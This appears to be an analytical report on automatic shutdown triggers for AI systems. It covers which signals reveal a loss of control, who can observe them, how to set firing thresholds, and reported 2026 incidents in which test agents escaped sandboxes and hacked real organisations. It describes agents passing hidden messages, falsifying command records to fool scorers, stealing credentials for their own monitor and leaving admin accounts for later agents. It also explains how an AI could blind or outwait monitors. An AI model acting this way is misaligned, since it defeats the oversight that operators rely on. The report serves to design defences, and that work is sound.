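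The failure rates don't carry over to an AI system that resists shutdown. The figure of 0.01 assumes that emergencies occur independently of the safeguard's state. An AI system that could see the safeguard's battery level might wait until the battery was flat, which gas in a well can't do. If a single channel has 0.02 hidden failures a year, a patient adversary that can see them has about an 18 percent chance of getting an opening within ten years, even if technicians repair each fault at the next yearly test.

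An adversary might also cause the failure. In the example above, only 5 percent of random faults affect both channels, but an intelligent attacker would look for those faults. Data on batteries and valves can't put an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. Drills are also weaker evidence here, because a system that recognises a drill could wait until the drill is over before interfering with the trigger. Having skilled people and other AI systems try to defeat the trigger would be more informative, although their failure wouldn't prove that a more capable system would also fail.

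Ordinary reliability calculations are still useful when an AI system is out of control but isn't working against the shutdown trigger. Knight's router did nothing to resist being shut off, so even a fairly unreliable automatic cutoff would probably have saved the firm most of its money.

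## What signals show that control has been lost, and who sees them?

Before Knight Capital's router did any damage, 97 emails had mentioned the error, but they triggered no response. A shutdown trigger for AI needs evidence that an instrument can detect without relying on someone to read a message, and that stays reliable even if the system tries to change it. Such evidence is scarce. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

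### Four kinds of evidence

The evidence that is easiest to collect comes from the agent itself and from the operating system and other programs that run it. It includes the agent's summary of its work, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and the list of programs running on the server. An agent that gains control of the server can fake all of this evidence.

Logs record what an agent does, such as opening files, running commands and requesting permissions. To hide something, the agent has to find and change the right entries, which is harder than writing a misleading summary. It is harder still if the server immediately sends each entry to another machine that accepts additions but not changes. The agent might then block new entries, but it couldn't remove the old ones, and the gap would be a warning sign.

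Equipment outside the system can record signals such as power draw, outgoing traffic, attestation from chips, unexplained spending and accounts that nobody remembers opening. Complaints from outsiders, such as a company whose server an agent has broken into, usually arrive late, but the agent can't easily delete them.

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven indicators of loss of control:

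- scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators;
- deception;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- unauthorised resource acquisition;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a wrong goal that looked right during training;
- drift, a gradual weakening of the system's good behaviour after release.

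Most of these are hard to detect with a sensor. To notice deception, someone has to know the truth, and to notice goal misgeneralisation, someone has to compare what the system does with what people wanted. Unauthorised resource acquisition is the most promising one to monitor. The Institute lists its signs as odd requests to other programs, unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests and attempts to send data out. An instrument can count all of these, and some are visible from outside the company. Some kinds of drift are measurable too, because an unlogged change to the weights changes the file's digital fingerprint.

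### Who could notice

| Observer | What it can measure | Rough speed | Could the AI falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Written reasoning, actions, changes to weights and code | Seconds to minutes | Yes, if it can edit logs or write misleading reasoning |
| Deploying firm | Actions on the firm's systems, quality of results | Minutes for logs, weeks for results | Often, since it works on the same computers |
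| Cloud provider | Workloads, new accounts, traffic, bills | Minutes to a day | Only by breaking into the provider's own systems |
| Data-centre operator | Power, heat, traffic leaving the building | Seconds | Hard if the meters are on a separate network |
| Chip | How busy it is and, with attestation, what software it loaded | Under a second | Easy if the reading passes unsigned through host software |
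| Network carrier | Volume, timing and destination of traffic | Seconds to minutes | It can disguise the traffic but not change the carrier's count |
| Bank | Payments and account holders | Seconds to days | It can use a false identity but not erase the payment |
| Outside victim | Break-ins, damage, strange messages | Hours to months | It can hide its involvement or send fake complaints |
| Government | Tests, interviews, company reports | Days to months | Partly, because much of the evidence is second-hand |

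The developer sees the most signals and sees them first. After a security incident in 2026, OpenAI put much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning so that it could intervene sooner. According to *OpenAI Pauses Advanced AI Model After Repeated Security Evasions*, the company also introduced a monitor that examines the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something harmful. When the monitor detects suspicious behaviour, it pauses the agent and calls in a person.

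The system also has the most opportunity to distort the developer's evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology cites research showing that models don't always disclose their real reasoning in what they write. Agents may also know how the monitoring works. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes an OpenAI model monitoring coding agents that work inside the company and can inspect the safeguards. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a worse case, in which earlier versions of an AI designed most of the oversight mechanisms and the staff had no reliable way to check them.

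The firm that deploys an agent has the best idea of what the agent should be doing. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information). The specialists favoured two signs: an agent doing far more than its task requires, and an agent using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. An agent that maps the company's network when asked to tidy a spreadsheet would show both. Bollinger and colleagues rate activity at an inhuman pace as a weaker sign because it is easy to mimic. They also warn that as agents prove useful, staff check the agents' work less critically and lose track of what the agents have done.

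### Suppliers of computing, power and money

Cloud providers are well placed to notice an agent acquiring resources. Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) describes their logging services, which collect the data people need to spot anomalies, and their identity services, which control who and what can use each resource. A new account or permission would therefore show up quickly. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google Cloud offers alerts for sudden increases in spending, which may point to a compromised workload. An agent with access to the customer's mailbox might delete such an alert, but the provider would still have its own billing records.

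Bollinger and colleagues think the best place to look for an escaped agent is traffic to inference providers, the companies that run AI models for others. An agent without powerful chips of its own has to send its questions to a model running elsewhere, and a small number of cloud companies run the most capable models. However, this traffic looks much like traffic from ordinary automated programs, and the companies that can see it are not the ones currently watching for AI safety risks. An agent with its own chips may produce no such traffic.

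The data-centre operator can measure electricity use without access to the software. Power draw shows whether chips are working but not what they are working on. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, or one ten-thousandth of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre, so a meter on the building's main supply would miss it, but a meter on the server's rack should detect it.

Chips can measure their own activity more precisely, but if the readings pass through an operating system that the agent controls, the agent can alter them. Attestation addresses this with a signature that the host software cannot forge, but it only identifies the software. If people lose control of an approved model running on approved software, the attestation will look the same as before.

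A network carrier can count the data leaving a building and see where it goes, though encryption usually hides the contents. A running total can expose a theft that is too slow to exceed an hourly limit. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and an agent sends them out evenly over 30 days, at about 1.4 gigabytes an hour. If the building normally sends 2,000 gigabytes a month, the monthly total rises by half. If it normally sends 100,000 gigabytes, the total rises by 1 percent, which could easily pass for normal variation.

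Banks can block a suspicious payment within seconds, but an agent may not need much money. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could generate 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) a day for about $75. That would add about 0.2 percent to the bill of a company that spends $1 million a month on cloud computing. The agent might also break into other people's computers and pay nothing, or disguise its use of computing power the company has already bought.

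### Victims and governments

An outside victim may notice a break-in without knowing that an AI caused it. Reports from users are more common. Bollinger and colleagues describe a project in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. The centre found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. People choose which transcripts to share, so the figures don't measure how common the behaviour is, but they do show that complaints can reveal a pattern no single user would see.

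Governments mostly depend on what others tell them. Wasil and colleagues suggested in 2024 that US officials could interview researchers at the top three to five AI developers every month, test models, read company reports, take calls from whistleblowers and watch public sources for signs such as sudden purchases of AI hardware. But developers gave access for tests voluntarily, whistleblowers might not know whom to call, and the reporting requirements came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, still listed detecting emerging AI risks among the capacities the US government needed to strengthen. In China, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the authorities group AI security incidents with natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative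 AI services in September 2025.

None of this is fast enough to trigger an automatic shutdown directly. A government's main advantage is that it can compel others to share data. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of spotting an AI's unexpected connections or copies as low for outside observers but high for those with regulatory access. A regulator could combine a cloud provider's account records, a carrier's traffic counts, and a bank's payment records, which might not look alarming separately.

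### Why the channel matters

A normal reading is reassuring only if a loss of control would probably have changed it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that people have lost control of a system, and a monitor that would catch half of all such losses shows nothing unusual. If we ignore false alarms, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. If a second, independent monitor of the same quality also shows nothing unusual, it falls to about 0.25 percent.

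If the system can write to both monitors and would make them look normal after a loss of control, their readings provide no information, and the chance that control has been lost stays at 1 percent. If the system can't write to the monitors but they all read the same log, additional monitors may provide no more evidence than the first.

Independent measurements are especially useful for checking the system's own records. For example, a log might show a rack of chips as idle between two and four in the morning while the electricity meter shows it running at full load. Neither reading is alarming alone, but the mismatch means that the log is wrong or the meter is broken. A trigger can make this comparison automatically. The agent must not control the work schedule either, because it could then book its own job under a plausible name and the log would match the meter.

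The reading also has to reach the trigger without passing through the agent's network. One option is a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so the meter can send readings but nobody on the receiving side can use the link to reach the meter. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report on its 2026 Hugging Face incident is that the controls for preventing, detecting and mitigating a threat must be independent of one another.

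Independence between organisations matters too. A developer that owns its cloud may have separate teams with separate meters, but the same executives can overrule both teams. Bollinger and colleagues recommend a monitoring body that is independent of the leading AI developers and funded from outside the industry.

### The warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology combines its indicators into a scale with five warning levels above a baseline.

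| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators together in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
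| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the scale, explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that Level 3 differs from Level 4 in whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but at Level 4 that ability may start to break down, and the system may be working against its safety mechanisms. The Institute adds that by then such systems may already be in use on a large scale and may act faster than people can respond. A shutdown trigger set at Level 4 would therefore come too late.

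But Level 3 is also a poor trigger, because the scale mostly describes incidents across many systems. The 698 incidents from the transcript project arguably fit Level 3, although the Institute takes no position on which level applies. A trigger tied to that level might have shut down every AI system it covered, including those that were behaving properly.

The scale could instead determine how strict each system's trigger should be. The Institute compares the scale to the UK's terrorism threat levels, which help security staff decide how much protection to use. At Level 3, an AI company might lower its traffic limits or require expiring permissions to be renewed more often. The trigger would still respond to readings from the individual system.

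Pausing an individual system makes sense at the first clear sign of unauthorised resource acquisition, which would be an isolated Level 2 incident on the Institute's scale. The clearest signs are events that should never happen, such as a connection to an unapproved address. A company can also plant a decoy password that no legitimate task requires, so that any use of it is a clear sign. For weaker signs, such as a modest rise in spending, the trigger could require a second sign before it fires.

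Specialists have not agreed on limits like these. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, how safeguards might affect those capabilities, or which warning signs are best. AI companies' safety frameworks also had no consistent approach to escalation. Detection relied on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by outside evaluators. It was harder still for openly available models, since people can run and modify them with little oversight. A company can set a traffic limit for its own servers without such agreement, but a government that wants to shut down somebody else's data centre needs a threshold that both sides recognise.

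Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers mainly for accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too quickly for people to intervene, but prefers a planned series of steps that people authorise for an AI that deliberately opposes its overseers, because the AI will adapt to each one. When a sensor detects an unexplained connection, that signal alone does not show which case it is. Pausing one system causes little enough disruption to automate in both cases. Closing a national network or a power station could do enormous harm, so it is reasonable to leave that decision to people.

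### When every reading looks normal

Loss of control is hardest to detect when an agent acts only within its permissions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls such an agent a "synthetic insider threat". It can accumulate data, credentials and influence without any single step breaking a rule. Unlike a human insider, it has no social life in which colleagues might notice something odd.

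An outside monitor can still rule some things out. If a carrier counts 10 gigabytes leaving on a line in a month, nobody sent a one-terabyte file over it that month. If every rack's power draw matches its recorded workload, a large unrecorded job is unlikely. These conclusions hold only for the monitored lines and racks. An employee could still have carried a disk out of the building, or a copy could already be running elsewhere.

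An outside monitor also cannot tell what an agent's approved work is for. An agent that plans a company's purchases could start to favour suppliers that suit a goal of its own while using the same electricity, accounts and network connections as an honest agent. To detect the change, a monitor would have to judge whether the agent's recommendations still serve the company, and much of the evidence for that is inside the company. Bollinger and colleagues describe company-hosted agents as almost entirely opaque to outside observers, and conclude that observers using open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

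An outsider is more likely to notice that control has been lost if the agent acquires computing power, network access or money without permission, because this can leave records with suppliers. An agent that already has everything it needs may never acquire more.

A gradual loss of control may involve no hidden goal and no single event to detect. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes a way to track it using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. The method is to count, over time, the humans and AIs in "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. If people matter less and less to the outcome, human control is eroding, even if every computer is working as intended.

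A company could count how often its staff overrule an agent. A low number may mean that the agent's proposals are good or that the staff have stopped paying attention. To find out which, the company could mix faulty proposals with the real ones. If reviewers caught nine out of ten last year and catch three out of ten now, oversight has weakened, whatever the agent's intentions. The company would have to keep the agent from knowing which proposals are fake, because it could otherwise warn the reviewers about only those.

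This test takes weeks or months and covers only errors that people know how to plant. A capable agent could still mislead attentive reviewers in ways that nobody has thought to test. In that case, a trigger that requires an abnormal reading would never fire. The system would stop only under a rule that doesn't depend on detecting anything, such as a permission that expires on a fixed date.

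## What did the incidents of 2026 show about detecting and stopping a system?

In 2026 several AI developers and a British government institute found that agents they were testing had attacked real organisations over the internet. The operators had lost control because oversight no longer constrained the agents, but they could have switched off the machines at any time. The incidents therefore provide good evidence about how long people take to notice a loss of control, but much less about how to stop a system that resists.

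Most of the agents were taking tests of hacking skill. In such a test, developers turn off some of the safeguards that would normally block an agent and ask it to break into a practice target, to measure what it can do.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. They did this mainly to learn how the test was scored. The timeline of OpenAI's response comes from the company's own technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did, but OpenAI's detection and response were outside its scope.

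Many of OpenAI's research jobs had no direct internet access but could install software from a shared internal store. According to OpenAI, an agent in training tried to get online through the store on 8 May and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and agents were also using the store to leave each other messages. An internal team noticed the internet access and the messages around that time, but OpenAI's report describes no action in response.

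On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and saw that the agents were passing messages through the store, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before. Responders discovered this only after the agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

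Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet again. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. They had administrator-level access to several clusters within 13 hours of first running commands on one machine there. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring that connected several signals. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents they were. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so they switched to an openly available model on their own computers. OpenAI got in touch on 17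 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking the company's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime the agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that these included credentials for the monitoring tool itself. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

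In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is a fair account of how the attack on OpenAI's own systems was found, but Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's alert on 19 July.

Confirming the shutdown took longer than ordering it. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference for the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, ten days after responders began stopping the tests.

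### Anthropic's old transcripts

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Reviewers found signs of internet access that day, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April, 12 to 16 weeks before the reviewers found it. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

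These agents could reach the internet without defeating any barrier, because Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environment, had left it connected. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew this, and Anthropic had told the models that they were offline. Anthropic found in a later assessment that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. The transcripts recorded the break-ins, but nobody had looked for them.

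One outside safeguard did work quickly. In the second incident, Claude uploaded malicious software to a public registry, whose security system automatically removed it after about an hour. By then the software had run on 15 real computers. The security system could remove it without identifying an AI as the source, which is an advantage of cutoffs that respond to the harmful act itself.

The models' own restraint was less dependable. In all four runs of one incident, an older Claude model recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer test model in another incident stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports on his weblog that Google's models also stopped in three similar cases. He adds that Google had known about the cases since July but disclosed them in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Other companies may know of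 incidents that they have not made public.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites. One, a false tip to the Philadelphia police, took two months to detect and report. A short message on a web form adds almost nothing to a company's outgoing traffic, so a limit on volume would have missed it. A list of approved addresses could have caught it if the police website wasn't on the list.

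### Meta's missing timeline

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. Meta said that a configuration mistake by Irregular had given a model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had also changed the victim's internal systems.

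Meta's statement leaves out when the break-in happened, who noticed it and when the model stopped. Without dates, outsiders can't tell whether Meta's monitoring caught the model or the company found out only after Anthropic reported the fault to Irregular. Two days after the statement, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to question whether its real-time detection and containment were adequate.

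Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* quotes Irregular as calling the Meta incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. If so, two competing companies with separate staff and models had a common-cause failure, because both relied on the same supplier to keep their tests offline.

### The fastest response

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had the shortest delay. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test in July. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

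This activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test started reading the agent's records within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

AISI was partly lucky to detect the agent. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so ordinary connections raised no alarm. The agent triggered the alert by using Tor to get around restrictions on a website, and might not have done so if it had found another way. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general security monitoring and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

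| | OpenAI | Anthropic (July report) | AISI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised act | 8 May (failed attempt); online by 26 May | April | 25 July | Not published |
| First signal | About 26 May; alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | 23 July | 28 July | Not published |
| Who noticed | Internal team, then monitoring tool; Hugging Face noticed its own breach | Staff reviewing old transcripts | Security team | Not published |
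| Who understood, and when | OpenAI and Hugging Face, 20 July | Reviewers, 24 July | Testing team, 28 July | Not published |
| What people switched off | The tests, then the whole model family | All hacking tests | All runs; machines isolated | Not published |
| Confirmed stopped | Last known version on 29 July | End times of the runs not published | Within an hour of the alert | Not published |
| From first act online to stopping the tests | 54 days | 12 to 16 weeks | About 3 days | Not published |

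### Would a trigger have fired sooner?

Anthropic needed only a simple trigger that paused a supposedly offline test as soon as it contacted an outside address. This would have fired in April, at the first connection. It would probably have worked for Meta too, if Irregular is right that the fault was the same. A false alarm would interrupt a test, which staff could run again. The trigger would have to measure the actual traffic, because the people in charge believed there was none.

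OpenAI's case is harder because the software store was allowed to fetch files from outside. A sensor on the test machines would have detected them connecting to the store, which was permitted. A monitor on the store's own outgoing line, with a list of approved software sources, should have raised an alert by 26 May. Even if OpenAI had installed it only when the tests resumed in July, it should have raised an alert on 8 July, when the agents opened a public bug-tracking page, three days before they got into Hugging Face. The monitor would have needed to run on separate equipment because agents had already shown they could take over the store. Pausing the store would also have interrupted other research that depended on it.

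The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, so a rule that paused any test after an unexpected network scan would have given OpenAI plenty of time to respond. But hacking tests often require agents to scan a network, so the rule would have to exempt scans of the practice target, or it would stop many tests that were going as planned.

An earlier pause might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI interrupted the agents' activity on 5 July, when it took the store offline. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests two days later, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. The pause gave OpenAI time for a review, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

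OpenAI has since tightened its rules. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the tests would have stopped at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. However, responders connected that alert to the hacking tests only later, so to stop the right agents in time they might have had to halt everything that could have caused the alert. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop tests of a given type across the company.

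The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. This would be a useful safeguard when staff are absent, but it wouldn't have ended the test on 27 June, because staff answered the alert and let the test continue.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company made this estimate already knowing what to look for, and an earlier alert would have helped only if people had acted on it.

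Anthropic has gone further and built a complete trigger, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It is a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. If a model aggressively probes the edges of its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Only 6 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review involved a break-in, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would have ended about 141 harmless runs, a minor loss when the runs are only tests.

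AISI would have gained little by automating the response to its Tor alert, because its staff needed only an hour to respond, while the agents had already been active for up to three days. An earlier signal would have helped more. AISI could have paused any run that tried to create an account or publish something, while still letting the agents download tools, as it wanted. This would have made the tests less realistic, because a human attacker can create accounts and publish things.

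### Nobody had to force a shutdown

The accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI don't describe any agent trying to prevent its own shutdown. The operators knew which machines the tests used and could end the tests with ordinary commands. A system that tried to avoid shutdown would be much harder to stop, and a few details of the OpenAI incident suggest how such an attempt might unfold.

Some agents learned to falsify their own records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples were small, obvious trials meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. But OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the transcripts it gave METR, or if the two organisations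 are describing different runs. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts, including agents running one of the models involved in the attack, so it may have missed subtler cases.

The stolen credentials for the monitoring tool are more worrying, because that tool produced the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Agents that wanted to stay hidden would have had a reason to try using the credentials, though OpenAI's report doesn't describe them doing so.

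Ending a run also leaves in place whatever the agent has stored elsewhere. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator access. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. A trigger that only ended the runs would have left these accounts and storage areas available to later agents.

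## How sure must one be before firing?

A mistaken pause does little harm when it only interrupts a hacking test. Pausing a system that handles a bank's fraud checks does more, so its operator has to decide how likely a loss of control must be to justify a shutdown. The operator may never be certain that control has been lost, but shutting the system down at every odd reading would make it useless.

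### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that people have lost control, given everything the sensors show. Let L be the harm if a real loss goes unstopped and C the cost of a false trip. Assume for now that a shutdown prevents all of the harm. An operator who does nothing can expect to lose pL. An operator who fires can expect to lose (1 − p)C, because a false trip happens only if people still have control. Firing is better when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

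p > C/(C + L)

With C = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent. At that threshold, the operator should fire even though about 99 shutdowns in 100 would be mistakes. The numbers in this section's worked examples are illustrative.

A shutdown that comes late or leaves something running may prevent only a fraction r of the harm, which raises the threshold to C/(C + rL). The threshold is about 2 percent when r is 0.5 and about 9 percent when r is 0.1. An operator with a slow or weak actuator therefore needs to be more certain before firing, because firing carries the same risk of a false trip but gives less protection.

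Operators can also delay shutdown to investigate. Suppose an hour's investigation would settle whether people have lost control, but if they have, the delay would do extra harm D. If p is the probability that control has been lost, waiting does pD of extra harm on average. Firing at once is better only if p exceeds C/(C + D), where C is the harm from a needless shutdown. That threshold is 17 percent if D is 5 times C, and 2 percent if D is 50 times C. There is time to investigate an agent that is gradually skewing a purchasing plan, but there may not be if an agent is sending out its own weights, because nobody can reliably recall the copy. The calculation also assumes that the investigators reach the right answer, which is doubtful if they rely on the system's own logs.

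If L is uncertain, the operator should use the average value of L in the formula. Suppose a loss of control has a 90 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm and a 10 percent chance of doing 10,000. The average is 1,009, so the threshold is about 0.1 percent. An operator who used the most likely harm, 10, would set the threshold at 9 percent.

The threshold therefore depends heavily on how people judge unlikely catastrophes, for which they have almost no data. If someone's estimate of L is large enough, the threshold falls below the probability they would assign to a loss of control on an ordinary day. The rule would then keep the system off permanently, which amounts to an argument against running it at all.

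### A thousand clusters

Operators can easily overestimate p when an alarm sounds. Suppose a company runs 1,000 server clusters, and the monitor on each gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of days. The company then gets 1,000 × 365 × 0.001 = 365 false alarms a year. If there is one real loss of control a year and the monitor catches it, an alarm is genuine about 1 time in 366, or 0.27 percent. This is below the 1 percent threshold, so the company shouldn't shut down a cluster because of a single alarm unless L is more than 365 times C.

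The company could instead require alarms from two independent monitors on the same cluster on the same day. False alarms would fall to 365,000 × 0.001², or about 0.4 a year. But the company would miss more real losses. If each monitor independently catches 90 percent of them, both will catch the same loss only 81 percent of the time. The table compares the average yearly cost of four rules, assuming one real loss a year and C = 1.

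| Rule | False trips a year | Real losses missed | Yearly cost if L = 100 | Yearly cost if L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fire | 0 | 100% | 100 | 10,000 |
| Fire if one particular monitor alarms | 365 | 10% | 375 | 1,365 |
| Fire if either of two monitors alarms | 730 | 1% | 731 | 830 |
| Fire only if both alarm | 0.4 | 19% | 19 | 1,900 |

When L is 100, requiring both alarms is by far the best rule, and firing on a single alarm is worse than having no trigger. When L is 10,000, the company should fire on either alarm, even though this causes two false trips a day.

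These results assume that the monitors are independent. If 5 percent of each monitor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other, such as a routine software update that changes both readings, the company gets about 18 double false alarms a year instead of 0.4. Requiring both alarms also helps an AI system that is trying to hide, since it has to fool only one of the monitors to prevent a shutdown.

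### The withdrawal of June 2026

Some of the best recent evidence on C comes from a shutdown ordered for reasons other than a loss of control. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners only. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source who said the company had 90 minutes to comply.

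*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The shutdown therefore cut off more users than the government's order required. Similarly, a trigger that can stop only a whole data centre will stop more than necessary when only one agent is suspect.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, attackers could have used those models instead, and the withdrawal prevented very little harm. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government's side is harder to assess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*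 notes that the government had not published the order.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. A reviewer in ServeTheHome's *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a programming project that stopped because the older Claude models were much less accurate at it. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), the head of a British AI company says that European businesses had no ready alternative.

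Fable 5 returned for all users on 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved US organisations, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The lasting financial damage seems to have been modest. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, kept its median valuation of Anthropic near $1.1 trillion and estimated that lifting the ban undid half to three-quarters of the damage to its pessimistic forecasts. Anthropic still warned investors that similar actions could seriously harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

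Customers had used the models for only three days, so withdrawing a model they had relied on for a year would probably be much more disruptive. The length of the outage also matters, and these models were unavailable for more than 18 days, over 400 times as long as a one-hour pause. A company that can review a shutdown quickly has a lower C and can therefore use a more sensitive trigger.

### Why a power cut would cost more

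The June withdrawal was much less disruptive than a power cut. Anthropic kept all its other models running, so customers could switch to an older one, and their accounts still worked. Cutting the power to a data centre would stop every model and any unrelated work running there. Staff would then have to restart the equipment and repair any files the cut had damaged.

Cutting the power to a whole district would also affect people who have never used the AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) values the electricity lost in a long blackout at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a 12-hour blackout in an area that uses 1,000 megawatts would cost $120 million to $180 million. An average like this is a poor guide to the cost to a particular hospital.

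The harm from stopping an AI system also depends on which services rely on it, how long they lose it and what they can use instead. *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, a report by IBM, suggests that many companies don't know the answers. In IBM's survey of 1,000 executives, only 9 percent claimed an excellent understanding of what their AI depends on, 71 percent said switching their main supplier would be difficult, and 81 percent expected severe or critical disruption from a seven-day outage. IBM sells AI services, so the survey is better evidence of what executives fear than of what would happen.

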